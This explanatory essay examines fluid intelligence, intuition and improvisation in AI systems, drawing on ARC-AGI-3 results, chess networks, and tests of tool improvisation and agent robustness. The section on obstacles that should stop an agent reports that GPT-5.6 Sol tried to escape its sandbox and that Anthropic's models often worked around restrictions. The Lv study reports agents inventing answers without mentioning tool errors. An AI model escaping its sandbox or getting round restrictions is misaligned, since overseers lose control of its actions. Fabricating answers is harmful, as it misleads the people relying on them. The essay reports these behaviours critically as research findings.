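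AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Case and Danger compare this with the top private scores of 2025, which come from a different set of puzzles. When they combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, the combination scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. AlexNot's search evidently solved some puzzles that NVARC missed.

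AlexNot's developers conclude that symbolic reasoning alone can show some fluid intelligence. A sceptic could reply that the program's success shows how many of the puzzles a simple search can solve once people have chosen the right building blocks. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the program finds rules that nobody gave it but can build them only from the pieces its developers chose.

This makes low scores hard to interpret. In a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, the winning entry was a small image network that learned which actions would change the screen and tried as many as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by coming across solutions as it explored. The best language models scored under 1% on the full test in March 2026. The two tests used different games, but the image network's higher score doesn't show that it had more fluid intelligence than Claude Opus 4.6.

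A score near 100% is much harder to get this way, because a player who needs five times as many actions as people gets only 4% for a level. AlexNot also doesn't play the games; Case and Danger have only sketched how it might. So the success of simple search on some grid puzzles isn't a good reason to discount Astra's results on the games.

### From the score to fluid intelligence

In each hidden ARC-AGI-3 game, the player must discover the rules, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in about as few actions as people needed. Unless the hidden games leaked or closely matched games in its training, it had no learned solution to rely on, so this result is direct evidence of fluid intelligence, at least in small games.

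It also counts against a strong form of the "mostly crystallised" hypothesis, which implied that language models would do badly in games where the usual rules of thumb fail. This prediction looked right in March, but by September it looked wrong. Defenders of the hypothesis could say that models have now learned good rules of thumb for exploring new games. That would fit the evidence but make the hypothesis much harder to disprove.

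The games leave out many difficulties of real work. The foundation designed them so that people could finish each one in about 20 minutes. The rules require no specialist knowledge, the result of an action appears at once, the player can restart a level after a mistake, and nothing changes while the player is thinking. A model that learns such games quickly might still fail at a job where feedback takes weeks or where a mistake can't be undone.

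### What Chollet and ARC Prize conclude

When o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, Chollet wrote that passing the test did not amount to achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI). He proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

In its technical report on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation accepted that reasoning models had some fluid intelligence but argued that it was tied to what they knew. On this view, models can automate work in any field where they have enough knowledge and can get exact feedback on their answers, whereas human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". This contrast was too sharp even then, since a person who knows no chemistry can't plan a synthesis however well they reason. Results since then have weakened it further, because the games require very little knowledge. The foundation could still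 defend it by arguing that developers have made games of this kind a field their models know.

In December, ARC Prize took a more favourable view of the models. According to Faisal, its team said that leading AI systems had shown they could work exhaustively through open problems once somebody had stated them formally, and gave the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example. The team said that such work draws on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: choosing goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

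ARC Prize now plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It targets what the team calls the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. If models fail these tasks, that will count as a gap between models and people in Chollet's sense only if ordinary people find the tasks easy, and most people don't find it easy to invent things.

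## Intuition, and where it stops being reliable

In the ARC games, a model can reason for any length of time before each move. People often act well with hardly any deliberation, and they usually attribute this to intuition. Intuition is fast judgement that comes from recognising a pattern, without explicit steps. If it depends on patterns from past cases, it should be least reliable when a case is new, but it might still help in choosing what to try first.

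### Stored rules or trained responses

Herbert Simon, in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A situation supplies a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Experts can't describe how this happens, just as people can't say which features let them recognise a friend. Simon modelled the process with if-then rules. In medicine, one rule might link certain symptoms to a diagnosis, and another might link the diagnosis to a treatment. He compared a store of such rules to an indexed encyclopedia.

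The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, argued that beginners follow rules, such as changing gear at ten miles an hour, but with experience learn to distinguish more kinds of situation and respond to each directly, without applying stored rules. His brother Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, describes a test in which the chess master Julio Kaplan had to add up numbers read out at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. One player's games are limited evidence, but they suggest that strong play in ordinary positions needs little conscious calculation.

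Hubert Dreyfus thought that artificial neural networks were a good model of this kind of skill, because they learn from experience by changing the strength of their connections rather than by adding entries to a list. Language models learn this way too. A network returns an answer to any input, even an unfamiliar one for which an encyclopedia might have no entry. But Dreyfus also saw that a network may group cases by a similarity its designers never had in mind, because any two things are alike in countless ways. Shintani's small addition network did something like this when it treated the position of a digit as important.

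On both accounts, intuition comes from past cases. Stuart Dreyfus accepts that an expert in an unfamiliar situation has to calculate, much as a beginner does.

### When people can trust it

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions worked. They compared their evidence in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and agreed that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

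Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it. Long-term political forecasting does not meet the first condition, and experts in it did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding meet the first condition, because the building still obeys the laws of physics, but not the second, because they have never practised in one like it.

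Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients he suspected and his hunches came true.

Pretraining gives a language model practice on trillions of tokens, with a correction on each. But this feedback concerns which words come next, so a model could learn exactly how people word a stock tip without learning anything about where the share price will go. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code comes closer to meeting both conditions, because a program can check each answer at once. Ratings from people or other models are riskier, because a model will learn to sound confident if the raters prefer confident answers.

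An out-of-distribution case usually fails the second condition, even if the world is regular. Kahneman and Klein found that people can't tell a skilled intuition from a faulty one by how sure they feel, so confidence doesn't help them spot such cases. About half the students at top American universities gave the wrong answer when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and asked for the price of the ball. They said 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Klein's experts did better at noticing that a situation was odd, which prompted them to stop and think.

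### Answers without a chain of thought

The nearest counterpart to intuition in a language model is an answer given without a chain of thought. The model then passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token, with no written intermediate results to build on. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning therefore shows roughly how much its fast judgement depends on familiarity. GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves on scrambled chessboards when it reasoned for longer, but in common positions it made few however long it reasoned.

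The improvement from reasoning can come from crystallised intelligence as well as fluid intelligence. For example, a model does better at long multiplication when it writes out the steps, but it is following a procedure it has practised. Each step in a chain of thought is also a fast judgement by the same network, so comparing the fast score with the score after reasoning can't completely separate intuition from reasoning.

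### Chess networks that don't search

Chess programs allow a cleaner comparison because developers can switch off the search through future moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network with 270 million weights to predict how the engine Stockfish would rate any legal move. It learned from 15.3 billion ratings taken from 10 million games. To play, it rates each legal move once and picks the one with the highest rating.

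The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids calling such networks "grandmaster" because nearly all the evidence comes from fast online games and matches between programs. Still, the network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. The rest were new, but they came from the same kind of game as the training data.

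The network was oddly bad at finishing games it had almost won. When several moves looked certain to win, it could switch plans from one move to the next, and sometimes drew the game as a result. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move in such cases.

Search also improved the results of older networks. The network that suggests moves for Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero solved 56.1% of the puzzles alone and 95.6% with a search of 400 simulations per move. The difference in their ratings implies that the version with search would take about 98% of the points in a match between the two. The equivalent network from Leela Chess Zero solved 88.6% alone and 99.6% with search, so search adds less when the network's intuition is better.

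Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for the source of such mistakes in one of Leela's networks. They worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer, but later layers replaced that move. Most of these puzzles (87.3%) required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Giving away pieces is normally a bad idea, so a preference for safe moves usually helps, but it was wrong in these positions. When the researchers weakened that preference inside the network, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

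A simple check would have caught most of these errors. In 97% of the puzzles, the network itself gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the right move than to the one after the move it chose. The network had also represented later moves in the winning line, so even a single pass can involve some looking ahead as well as recognition.

### The same intuition on strange boards

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to name Stockfish's best move. They removed from the training data every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, or with two bishops of one side on same-coloured squares. They then tested the network on such positions, on shuffled starting positions from the variant Chess960, and on artificial boards with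 up to 15 white knights and four white rooks against a lone king.

| Positions | Legal moves | Matched Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with unusual pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
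| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network kept to the rules far better than the language models did on scrambled boards, although nothing forced its moves to be legal. The quality of its moves is harder to judge. A player with 15 extra knights can probably win in dozens of ways, so a move that differs from Stockfish's top choice may not hurt the player's chances. The puzzles are a fairer test because each normally has only one good move, and the unusual pieces lowered accuracy on them by less than three percentage points. That counts against the idea that intuition fails as soon as a case leaves the training distribution.

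The effect was larger in whole games. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. It came last at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The Horde tournament used a version of Stockfish adapted to the variant. On the chess site Lichess, where the network played both people and programs, it was better than 48.5% of players at ordinary chess, 42.9% at Chess960 and 8.4% at Horde.

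Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Chess960 hurt the network less on Lichess than against Stockfish because people also rely on memorised openings, while Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way from any starting position. Horde changes the aim of the game as well. Black has no king to attack, so what the network learned about checkmate is of little use. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, perhaps because capturing pieces is a good idea in both Horde and standard chess.

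### A shortlist for the search

An intuition too unreliable to act on may still be useful for choosing what to examine first. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a neural network in this way. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains how AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, uses the method. The network gives each move a probability and estimates who is winning. The search explores the more probable moves first and turns to others if it finds strong replies to those. The network later trains on the results, which improves its next suggestions.

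In the usual rule, each simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and P is the probability the network gave it. N is the number of simulations so far, n is how many of them tried this move, and c is a constant, here 1. Suppose that the network gives its favourite move a probability of 0.6, and the search keeps finding it slightly better than even, at 0.1. If untried moves start with a Q of 0, a move with a probability of 0.2 gets its first trial within about five simulations. A move with a probability of 0.001 has to wait for more than 10,000.

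The right move therefore needs to be among the network's top choices, though not necessarily the first. Miłosz and colleagues found that when a strong Leela network got a puzzle wrong, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time. They then trained the network further by having it play against itself, still without search. In this kind of training, a network that rarely tries a move has few chances to learn that the move is good. The network learned to solve some of the near misses, but none of the puzzles in which it had originally given the right move a probability below about 5%.

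People seem to use intuition in a similar way. Klein's fire commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem. Kahneman and Klein also cite Adriaan de Groot's finding that chess grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often didn't consider the best ones at all. Gobet (2018) accused the Dreyfus brothers of ignoring this line of research. In reply, Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) quoted the brothers' own book, which describes a chess master who "puts calculation in the service of intuition" by working out a sequence of moves and then judging the resulting position by feel.

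A language model can do the same if something checks its proposals. Suppose each attempt at an unfamiliar problem has a 5% chance of being right. With 50 independent attempts and a reliable checker, the chance of finding a right answer is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If each attempt has only a 0.01% chance of being right, the chance of finding one falls to about 0.5%. Without a checker, the model has 50 answers and no good way to choose between them.

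### Judging what to research

Scientists have no set method for choosing a research question and often rely on intuition. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that language models should be better at predicting an experiment's result than at choosing a direction for years of work. Published papers describe many experiments with their results, so a model gets practice with feedback, though journals' preference for positive results could teach it to expect success too often. Feedback on a research direction takes years, and nobody learns what the rejected directions would have produced.

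In mathematics, a model can suggest many bad ideas and still be useful if a program rejects the faulty proofs. Testing a single idea in medicine may take a clinical trial, so the first few suggestions have to be good.

These predictions come from research on people and may not hold for models. One test would be to ask a model, without a chain of thought, to predict the results of experiments that finished after its training data ends. To pass, it would have to beat both specialists and a simple rule that always predicts the most common kind of result. If it did as well on experiments unlike any in the literature as on routine ones of similar difficulty, that would be strong evidence against the view that intuition works only on familiar cases.

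The claim that intuition guides search in new situations is easier to test in chess. Researchers could run the same search twice on strange boards, once with the network's suggestions and once with equal probability for every legal move. If the network's suggestions didn't help the search find good moves sooner, the claim would be wrong for those boards.

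## Improvisation, and how agents cope when their surroundings change

Intuition can supply a first idea in an unfamiliar situation, but a person or agent often has to act on it before knowing whether it is any good. Improvisation means working out a response to an unforeseen situation while acting in it, using whatever is available. A cook who can't find the rolling pin and uses a wine bottle instead is improvising. So is a software agent that finds another way to look up an address when its usual tool stops working.

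### Skill in a situation that occurs once

In his 1976 essay "Improvisation", published in the journal *Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that ordinary thinking is full of improvisation. Every situation is unique in some respects, so a person who merely repeated what worked before would often go wrong, while a person with no relevant training would have nothing to respond with. On Ryle's account, intelligent action therefore combines know-how with what he called "ad hockery". For instance, a driver who comes round a bend and finds a fallen tree uses her practice at braking and judging gaps to deal with an obstacle she has never met before.

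This makes improvisation very common. People do it in most conversations, because they rarely know what the other person will say next. (It is also a narrower claim than the argument that the world is always new, since Ryle's driver relies on what she has already learned.)

Ryle had earlier distinguished skills from habits. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, stress that he meant a difference in kind, so a skill isn't just a complicated habit. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, objects that Ryle ran together two senses of acting automatically. "Automatically" can explain a success, as when a pianist plays a scale well without attending to her fingers, or a mistake, as when a man drives to his old office on the first day of a new job because he wasn't attending to the route.

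Hertzberg's point is useful for thinking about language models. A practised response is fine in itself, but it becomes a fault when the model keeps using it after the situation has changed.

### Plans as resources

In the 1980s, many AI researchers treated action as the execution of a plan, with a program working out the steps and a machine then carrying them out. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, criticised this view in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). A canoeist may study some rapids from the bank and decide to keep left of the first rocks, but once in the water she has to respond to the current. The plan helps by getting her into a good position to use her skills. Suchman concluded that plans are resources for action but don't determine it.

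She also filmed people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system could detect little more than button presses and whether a cover was open, and it matched these to steps in its designers' plan. When users misunderstood an instruction, the system often couldn't detect this and kept giving instructions for a task they weren't doing.

Philip Agre and David Chapman made a related distinction in "What Are Plans For?" (1990). A plan can be like a program, which a machine executes, or like directions from a friend, which a traveller has to interpret on the way. "Turn left after the bakery" is still useful if scaffolding hides the bakery, provided the traveller can work out which building the friend meant. Agre and Chapman had earlier written Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin dodges bees and kicks blocks of ice at them. Pengi chose each move from what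 was on the screen at that moment, without making a plan, though its designers had already decided which features of the screen mattered.

A language-model agent can use plans in either way. It often writes a plan and then chooses each action after seeing the previous result, so it doesn't have to follow the plan. But if it has learned in training to continue a familiar sequence regardless of the results, it will behave much like the old planning programs.

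### Chance, deliberation and stored plans

An improvised response is unplanned, but it also has to suit the situation, which a random response does only by luck. *Collaborative Storytelling with Human Actors and AI Narrators* (Branch, Mirowski and Mathewson, 2021) describes a borderline case, two live shows in which GPT-3 supplied a narrator's lines. In one 12-minute scene GPT-3 produced 455 sentences, and a human operator chose which to read out and when. All five performers who filled in a survey were satisfied with how GPT-3 moved the story forward, but three slightly agreed that it mainly introduced absurd or random information.

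One performer described having to find a reason for the change when the narrator suddenly called their sad character happy. When the operator mistyped a character's name as "Sally" instead of "Sandra", a male actor stepped in to play Sally. The people seem to have done most of the improvising in these shows, by making odd lines fit.

Creative work without time pressure isn't improvisation either. A novelist can spend a year on a plot and throw away ten drafts. The engineers who helped the crew of Apollo 13 in 1970 partly improvised. They had to design an adapter for the spacecraft's air filters using only what was on board, such as plastic bags, cardboard and tape, before carbon dioxide reached a dangerous level. But they had time to build and test one on the ground before reading the instructions to the crew.

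A person can also meet a surprise with a prepared plan. A pilot whose only engine fails will go through a memorised drill, which isn't improvisation. But no drill specifies which field to land in, so the pilot has to improvise that choice. For a software agent, retrying a failed request three times is usually part of a stored routine, while working out that a different tool could supply the same information is closer to improvising.

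### Improvised tools

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) is a test named after a television hero who escapes from trouble using household objects. It has 1,683 short problems, one of which requires using a wine bottle as a rolling pin. GPT-4 drafted each problem, then added details that ruled out an earlier solution, such as an object's size or material, and finally added some objects that were no help. Three people checked each finished problem. They judged 377 impossible and 1,306 solvable, and 1,073 of the solvable ones required using an object unconventionally.

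On the solvable problems, GPT-4 gave an efficient solution 18.9% of the time, and 37.5% of its answers wouldn't have worked. It often misjudged what an object can do, for example by proposing to lift an egg yolk with chopsticks. On a sample of 323 problems, a randomly chosen answer from a person was right 65.1% of the time. Most of the seven models were right between 35% and 42% of the time, and even the best two, GPT-4 and Claude 2, did worse than people.

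GPT-4 did better than people on gardening, farming and fishing problems, but worse on household ones. People usually solved a problem well or failed completely, while more of GPT-4's answers were partly right or inefficient. GPT-4 was especially bad at recognising impossible problems, and tended to offer a solution anyway. Tian and colleagues improved the models' answers by having them check that each step was feasible, or list what each object could do before choosing a solution.

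These scores are three years old and are no guide to current models. Annotators also judged the solutions only by reading them, and nobody tested whether they worked.

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, used a narrower test with answers that are easier to mark. Each of its 20 questions takes away the usual tool for a job and offers some substitutes. For example, the choices for taking a hot cake out of the oven without mittens are a beach towel, a saucepan lid, a chef's hat and a balloon. Only the towel would work, but the lid and the hat are associated with cooking, so a model that relies on word associations should tend to pick one of them.

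In the larger of two experiments, 296 people answered one of three versions of the test. The models answered in ordinary text, without instructions to consider each object in turn:

| | Four options | Nine options | Four options as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 32.3% | – |
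| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% | – |

When GPT-4o was prompted to assess each object before choosing, its score with four options rose to 86.0%, which was not significantly different from people's.

Scores fell with nine options partly because people made fewer lucky guesses. Suppose people either know the answer or guess at random. To score 88.2% with four options, they must know about 84% of the answers. They would then score about 86% with nine options. They scored 79.1%, so most of the fall must have another cause. Perhaps the extra objects included more tempting wrong answers.

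The written answers show what changed between generations of models. In one question, the task is to carry water without a glass, and the right choice is a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 chose it 10% of the time. Its answers mentioned that swimming caps keep water out, but didn't apply the same property to keeping water in. GPT-4o chose it every time, and its explanation was that an upturned cap makes a small pouch.

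Both models did very badly when asked to choose a substitute for a knife to cut a cucumber into cubes. The correct answer was a ruler, which 80% of people chose, but the models mostly chose a peeler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that, without handling such objects, it may be hard to learn that a ruler can cut a cucumber even though it is blunt. This is plausible, but one question is not enough to establish it.

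Their test builds on an earlier one by Yiu and colleagues, in which adults scored 95.7%, children 85.2% and GPT-4 75.9%. Yiu and colleagues thought that learning from text might not be enough to find new uses for objects. Gjerde and colleagues reply that the children trailed the adults by more than GPT-4 trailed the children, and nobody concludes that children can't find new uses for objects.

They also asked 100 people how they had solved the problems. About 65% said they had pictured the objects in use, 23% had reasoned about the objects' properties, and 12% had relied on intuition. These self-reports may be inaccurate, but they give little support to the idea that people find improvised tools mainly by intuition.

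### Agents whose surroundings change

In these puzzles, the solver learns from the question that the usual tool is missing, but an agent at work may have to notice this for itself. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do so in a small artificial world where the researchers could change one thing at a time.

The agent had to answer questions about places using 12 tools. One tool gave a place's name from its phone number, another gave its coordinates from its name, and others gave ticket prices or distances. To find the coordinates for a phone number, the agent had to use two tools in a row. The places had random names such as "sgtdfxvz", so no model could have learned the answers from its training text.

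Lv and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on 6,050 tasks of this kind. One copy learned by imitating worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward mostly for correct answers. They then gave both copies 880 new tasks, first in the familiar conditions and then with changes to the questions, the tools, the tools' replies (the agent's observations) or the whole subject area:

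| Change | Trained by imitation | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Irrelevant text around the question | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| A tool gets a random code as its name | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| A familiar tool loses its job to a new one | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| All the main tools work in reverse | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| A tool returns an error that names a replacement | 57.3% | 89.1% |
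| A tool returns an error only | 55.3% | 67.7% |
| A tool returns nothing | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Medical registration instead of places | 59.2% | 87.8% |

(Where only one tool changed, the figure is an average over tests of three different tools. Many of the tasks didn't need the altered tool, so these rows understate the harm to those that did.)

Both copies performed almost as well when tools returned plain text instead of a structured format, or when the instructions used a different keyword for a tool's inputs.

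Reversing the tools hurt performance the most. In training, the agent could use a phone number to find a name, the name to find coordinates, and the coordinates to find a phone number. In the test, the tools followed this loop in reverse. The instructions described the new tools, and some tasks now took fewer steps, but both copies often acted as if the old order still applied.

The three rows about failing tools show how well each copy coped when another tool could do the job. The copy trained by reinforcement learning got 89.1% right when the error message named the replacement, 67.7% when the message reported only a failure, and 62.5% when the tool returned nothing. The two lower figures are better evidence about improvisation, because following an error message's advice is closer to obeying an instruction.

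The copy trained by imitation did badly even with the advice. In one test, a tool returned an error stating that a setting called "mode" now had to be 3. The reinforcement-learning copy repeated its request with the new setting, while the imitation copy made up a meaning for the change and looked up a phone number it didn't need. In another test, a tool that returned discounted ticket prices now used a factor of 0.1. For a discounted price of 18.8, the imitation copy correctly wrote 18.8 / 0.1 but gave the answer as 94 instead of 188. A factor of 0.2, which the training tasks used for children's tickets, would have given 94.

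Lv and colleagues think that imitation led the model to treat every reply as confirmation that its last step had worked, because this was always true in the worked solutions it learned from. This fits the results, but the reinforcement-learning copy also had practice with errors, since it received basic error codes whenever it misused a tool in training. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Irrelevant text around the question lowered the reinforcement-learning copy's score by 30 percentage points, but the imitation copy's by only 7.

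Both copies also had trouble with tasks that had become impossible. When a necessary tool failed permanently, the imitation copy usually made up an answer without mentioning the error, while the other copy often acknowledged the error but still made up an answer. Every training task had a solution, so neither copy had been trained on a case where giving up was the right response.

### Practising with disturbances

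Lv and colleagues then repaired the imitation copy by disturbing about 30% of its training examples. Some examples now included an unexpected reply, followed by a sensible recovery. Some ended in a fatal error and a refusal to answer. Others gave the tools new names and reworded their descriptions. The team retested each version on one hard change of each type, and measured how much accuracy it lost compared with ordinary conditions:

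| Disturbances in training | Familiar tool loses its job | Error names a replacement | Tools work in reverse | Refuses when a needed tool fails for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| Unexpected replies | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| New names and descriptions | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |
| All of these | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |

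Practising with everything undid most of the damage. The model's accuracy on the solvable tasks didn't collapse, so the practice hadn't made it refuse indiscriminately.

But training on each disturbance mostly helped with the problem it resembled. Practice with unexpected replies hardly helped the model refuse impossible tasks, and practice with refusing did little for the other problems. The team generated the disturbances without using the exact variations in the test, but the types overlap heavily. For example, the training data included tools that redirected the agent to a replacement, and one of the tests measures how agents handle such redirections. So much of the improvement probably came from bringing these changes inside the training distribution, and the results don't show that the model became better at improvising in general.

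One exception is that practice with new names and descriptions also reduced the loss when the tools worked in reverse, a change the practice didn't include. Perhaps a model that can't rely on names learns to read the descriptions, which helps with many other changes too. The size of this benefit is uncertain, because the detailed results give the unrepaired model's loss on reversed tools as about 52%, rather than 28%.

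These results come from a model with 7 billion weights, trained intensively on one narrow job. Today's leading agents are far larger and were trained with many more tools, so the study is better evidence about how narrow training affects a model than about how often a current agent would fail.

### A robot that guesses and checks

Another approach builds the guessing and checking into the software around the model. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) for a household robot that starts with a map of the furniture but doesn't know where smaller objects are or what every switch does.

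Suppose someone asks the robot for a zero-sugar drink. A language model, here GPT-4.1, generates two guesses, that there may be a drink in the fridge and that it may be sugar-free, along with a way to check each one. The robot can check for a drink once it is at the open fridge, but it has to hold the can up to its camera to check the label.

An ordinary planning program then looks for the series of actions that would reach the goal with the lowest total penalty if the guesses were right. An action that involves an object with an unchecked guess carries a penalty of 10 instead of 1, so the planner usually schedules the check first. If a check fails, the system records this, the language model makes a new guess and the planner starts again. In one run, the can from the fridge turned out to contain sugar, so the robot went on to the kitchen island and found the right one there.

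The robot can also learn what its actions do. When asked to turn off the living-room light, it pressed one of two switches, went to look, found the light still on, and went back to press the other. A second robot had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds. It guessed that each press of the plus button added 10 seconds, but saw the display go up by only 5 and revised its plan. The four presses it had first planned would have set the timer to 20 seconds.

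Xiao and colleagues compared this system with others in simulated houses and on five tasks in a real home. Planners that checked their guesses succeeded more often than planners that treated the same guesses as facts. A planner that didn't check might put away the first remote control it found, even though it was asked for the one with a red button. Checking didn't prevent every error, because the system sometimes misread what it saw, for example by mistaking a fish burger for a chicken one.

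The system resembles Suchman's canoeist more than the planning programs she criticised, because it is designed to revise its plans. But much of this ability came from its designers, who decided that the robot should make guesses about locations, properties and the effects of actions. The request also had to name anything missing from the robot's model of the home. So although the robot could find out which switch controlled the light, it relied on people to tell it that switches were relevant.

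### Obstacles that should stop an agent

Xiao and colleagues assumed that every task was possible and didn't let the language model label one impossible, so that the robot wouldn't stop too early. This makes sense when the task is finding a drink, but it is riskier when an obstacle is there for a reason.

Agents find their own ways round obstacles in longer tasks. This improvisation can be welcome, as when Claude Opus 4.6 used Python to generate Brainfuck, but it can also be unwanted. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to escape its sandbox during the ARC games, and Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

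A broken tool and one that somebody has deliberately switched off may return the same error message, so an agent can't always tell from the message whether it should look for another way. Rewarding only finished tasks makes this worse, because the agent never gains anything by stopping. Lv and colleagues showed that a small model can learn from examples to stop, but their examples covered only impossible tasks. An agent also has to recognise tasks that it could finish but shouldn't, which requires knowing what people would allow.

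### One try, with the clock running

An improviser often has to act within seconds and can't take the action back. None of these tests of models and agents reproduces both conditions. Gjerde and colleagues' participants answered quickly, taking about six or seven minutes for 20 questions, but nothing happened if they were slow. In Lv and colleagues' artificial world, a mistaken request did no damage and nothing changed while the model was writing. The same is true of the ARC games.

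The robot worked in a real home, but mistakes such as pressing the wrong light switch did no harm. Xiao and colleagues also repeated failed movements until they succeeded, and put things back by hand when the robot dropped an object, for instance. This was a reasonable way to study planning separately from clumsiness, but the results can't show how the robot would cope with lasting damage, such as a broken bowl.

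Allowing several attempts can make an agent look much more reliable than it is on a single attempt. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success and attempts are independent, an agent allowed four attempts will succeed 1 − 0.4^4, or about 97%, of the time. With only one attempt, the same agent will fail 40% of the time. Learning from a failed attempt is valuable, but a test should report success on the first attempt separately.

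The theatre shows that used GPT-3 came closest to real time pressure, with an audience watching and no chance to take a line back. But a person chose which lines to speak and when.

A better test would keep a simulated world running while the model writes, and make some mistakes permanent. For example, a pan of oil could catch fire in a simulated kitchen where the usual lid is missing. The fire would spread while the agent considered its options, and throwing water on it would end the attempt. The same model might pass on fast hardware and fail on slow hardware, so the result would describe the whole system, including the hardware. Rerunning each case with the simulation paused while the model writes would show whether the agent failed because it had no good idea or because the idea came too late.

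## Does generalisation require fluid intelligence or improvisation?

An agent whose surroundings change seems to need both fluid intelligence and improvisation, and people often conclude that all generalisation to unfamiliar cases needs them. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Reliable success on unfamiliar cases requires responses that the system hasn't stored.
2. Producing such a response takes fluid intelligence.
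3. Producing it while acting is improvisation.

A "response" could be an answer or a method of finding answers. The argument works only if the word means the same thing in the first two premises, and some very simple machines pose a problem for the argument whichever meaning is used.

### A calculator, a lookup table and a cautious agent

A pocket calculator that accepts eight-digit numbers can add any of 10^16 pairs, including pairs that nobody has typed in before. It works out each answer with a fixed rule its designers built in, rather than storing the answers. If "response" means an answer, the calculator satisfies the first premise but is a counterexample to the second, because it produces new answers without fluid intelligence. If "response" means a method, the second premise is more plausible, but the first is false, because the calculator succeeds with a method it already had.

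The calculator's designers may have needed fluid intelligence to find the rule, but the calculator doesn't need it to apply the rule. A trained model can find a rule without a designer. Li and Webb's small transformers learned a pattern from varied data and then applied it to words in reversed roles. We could call the training process fluid, but the finished model would still need only what it had already learned.

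In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine at the opposite extreme. It stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type at each point in an hour's conversation, so it can talk as well as a person just by looking up its replies. Block concluded that the machine would have no intelligence of its own, and that any intelligence in its replies would belong to the people who wrote them.

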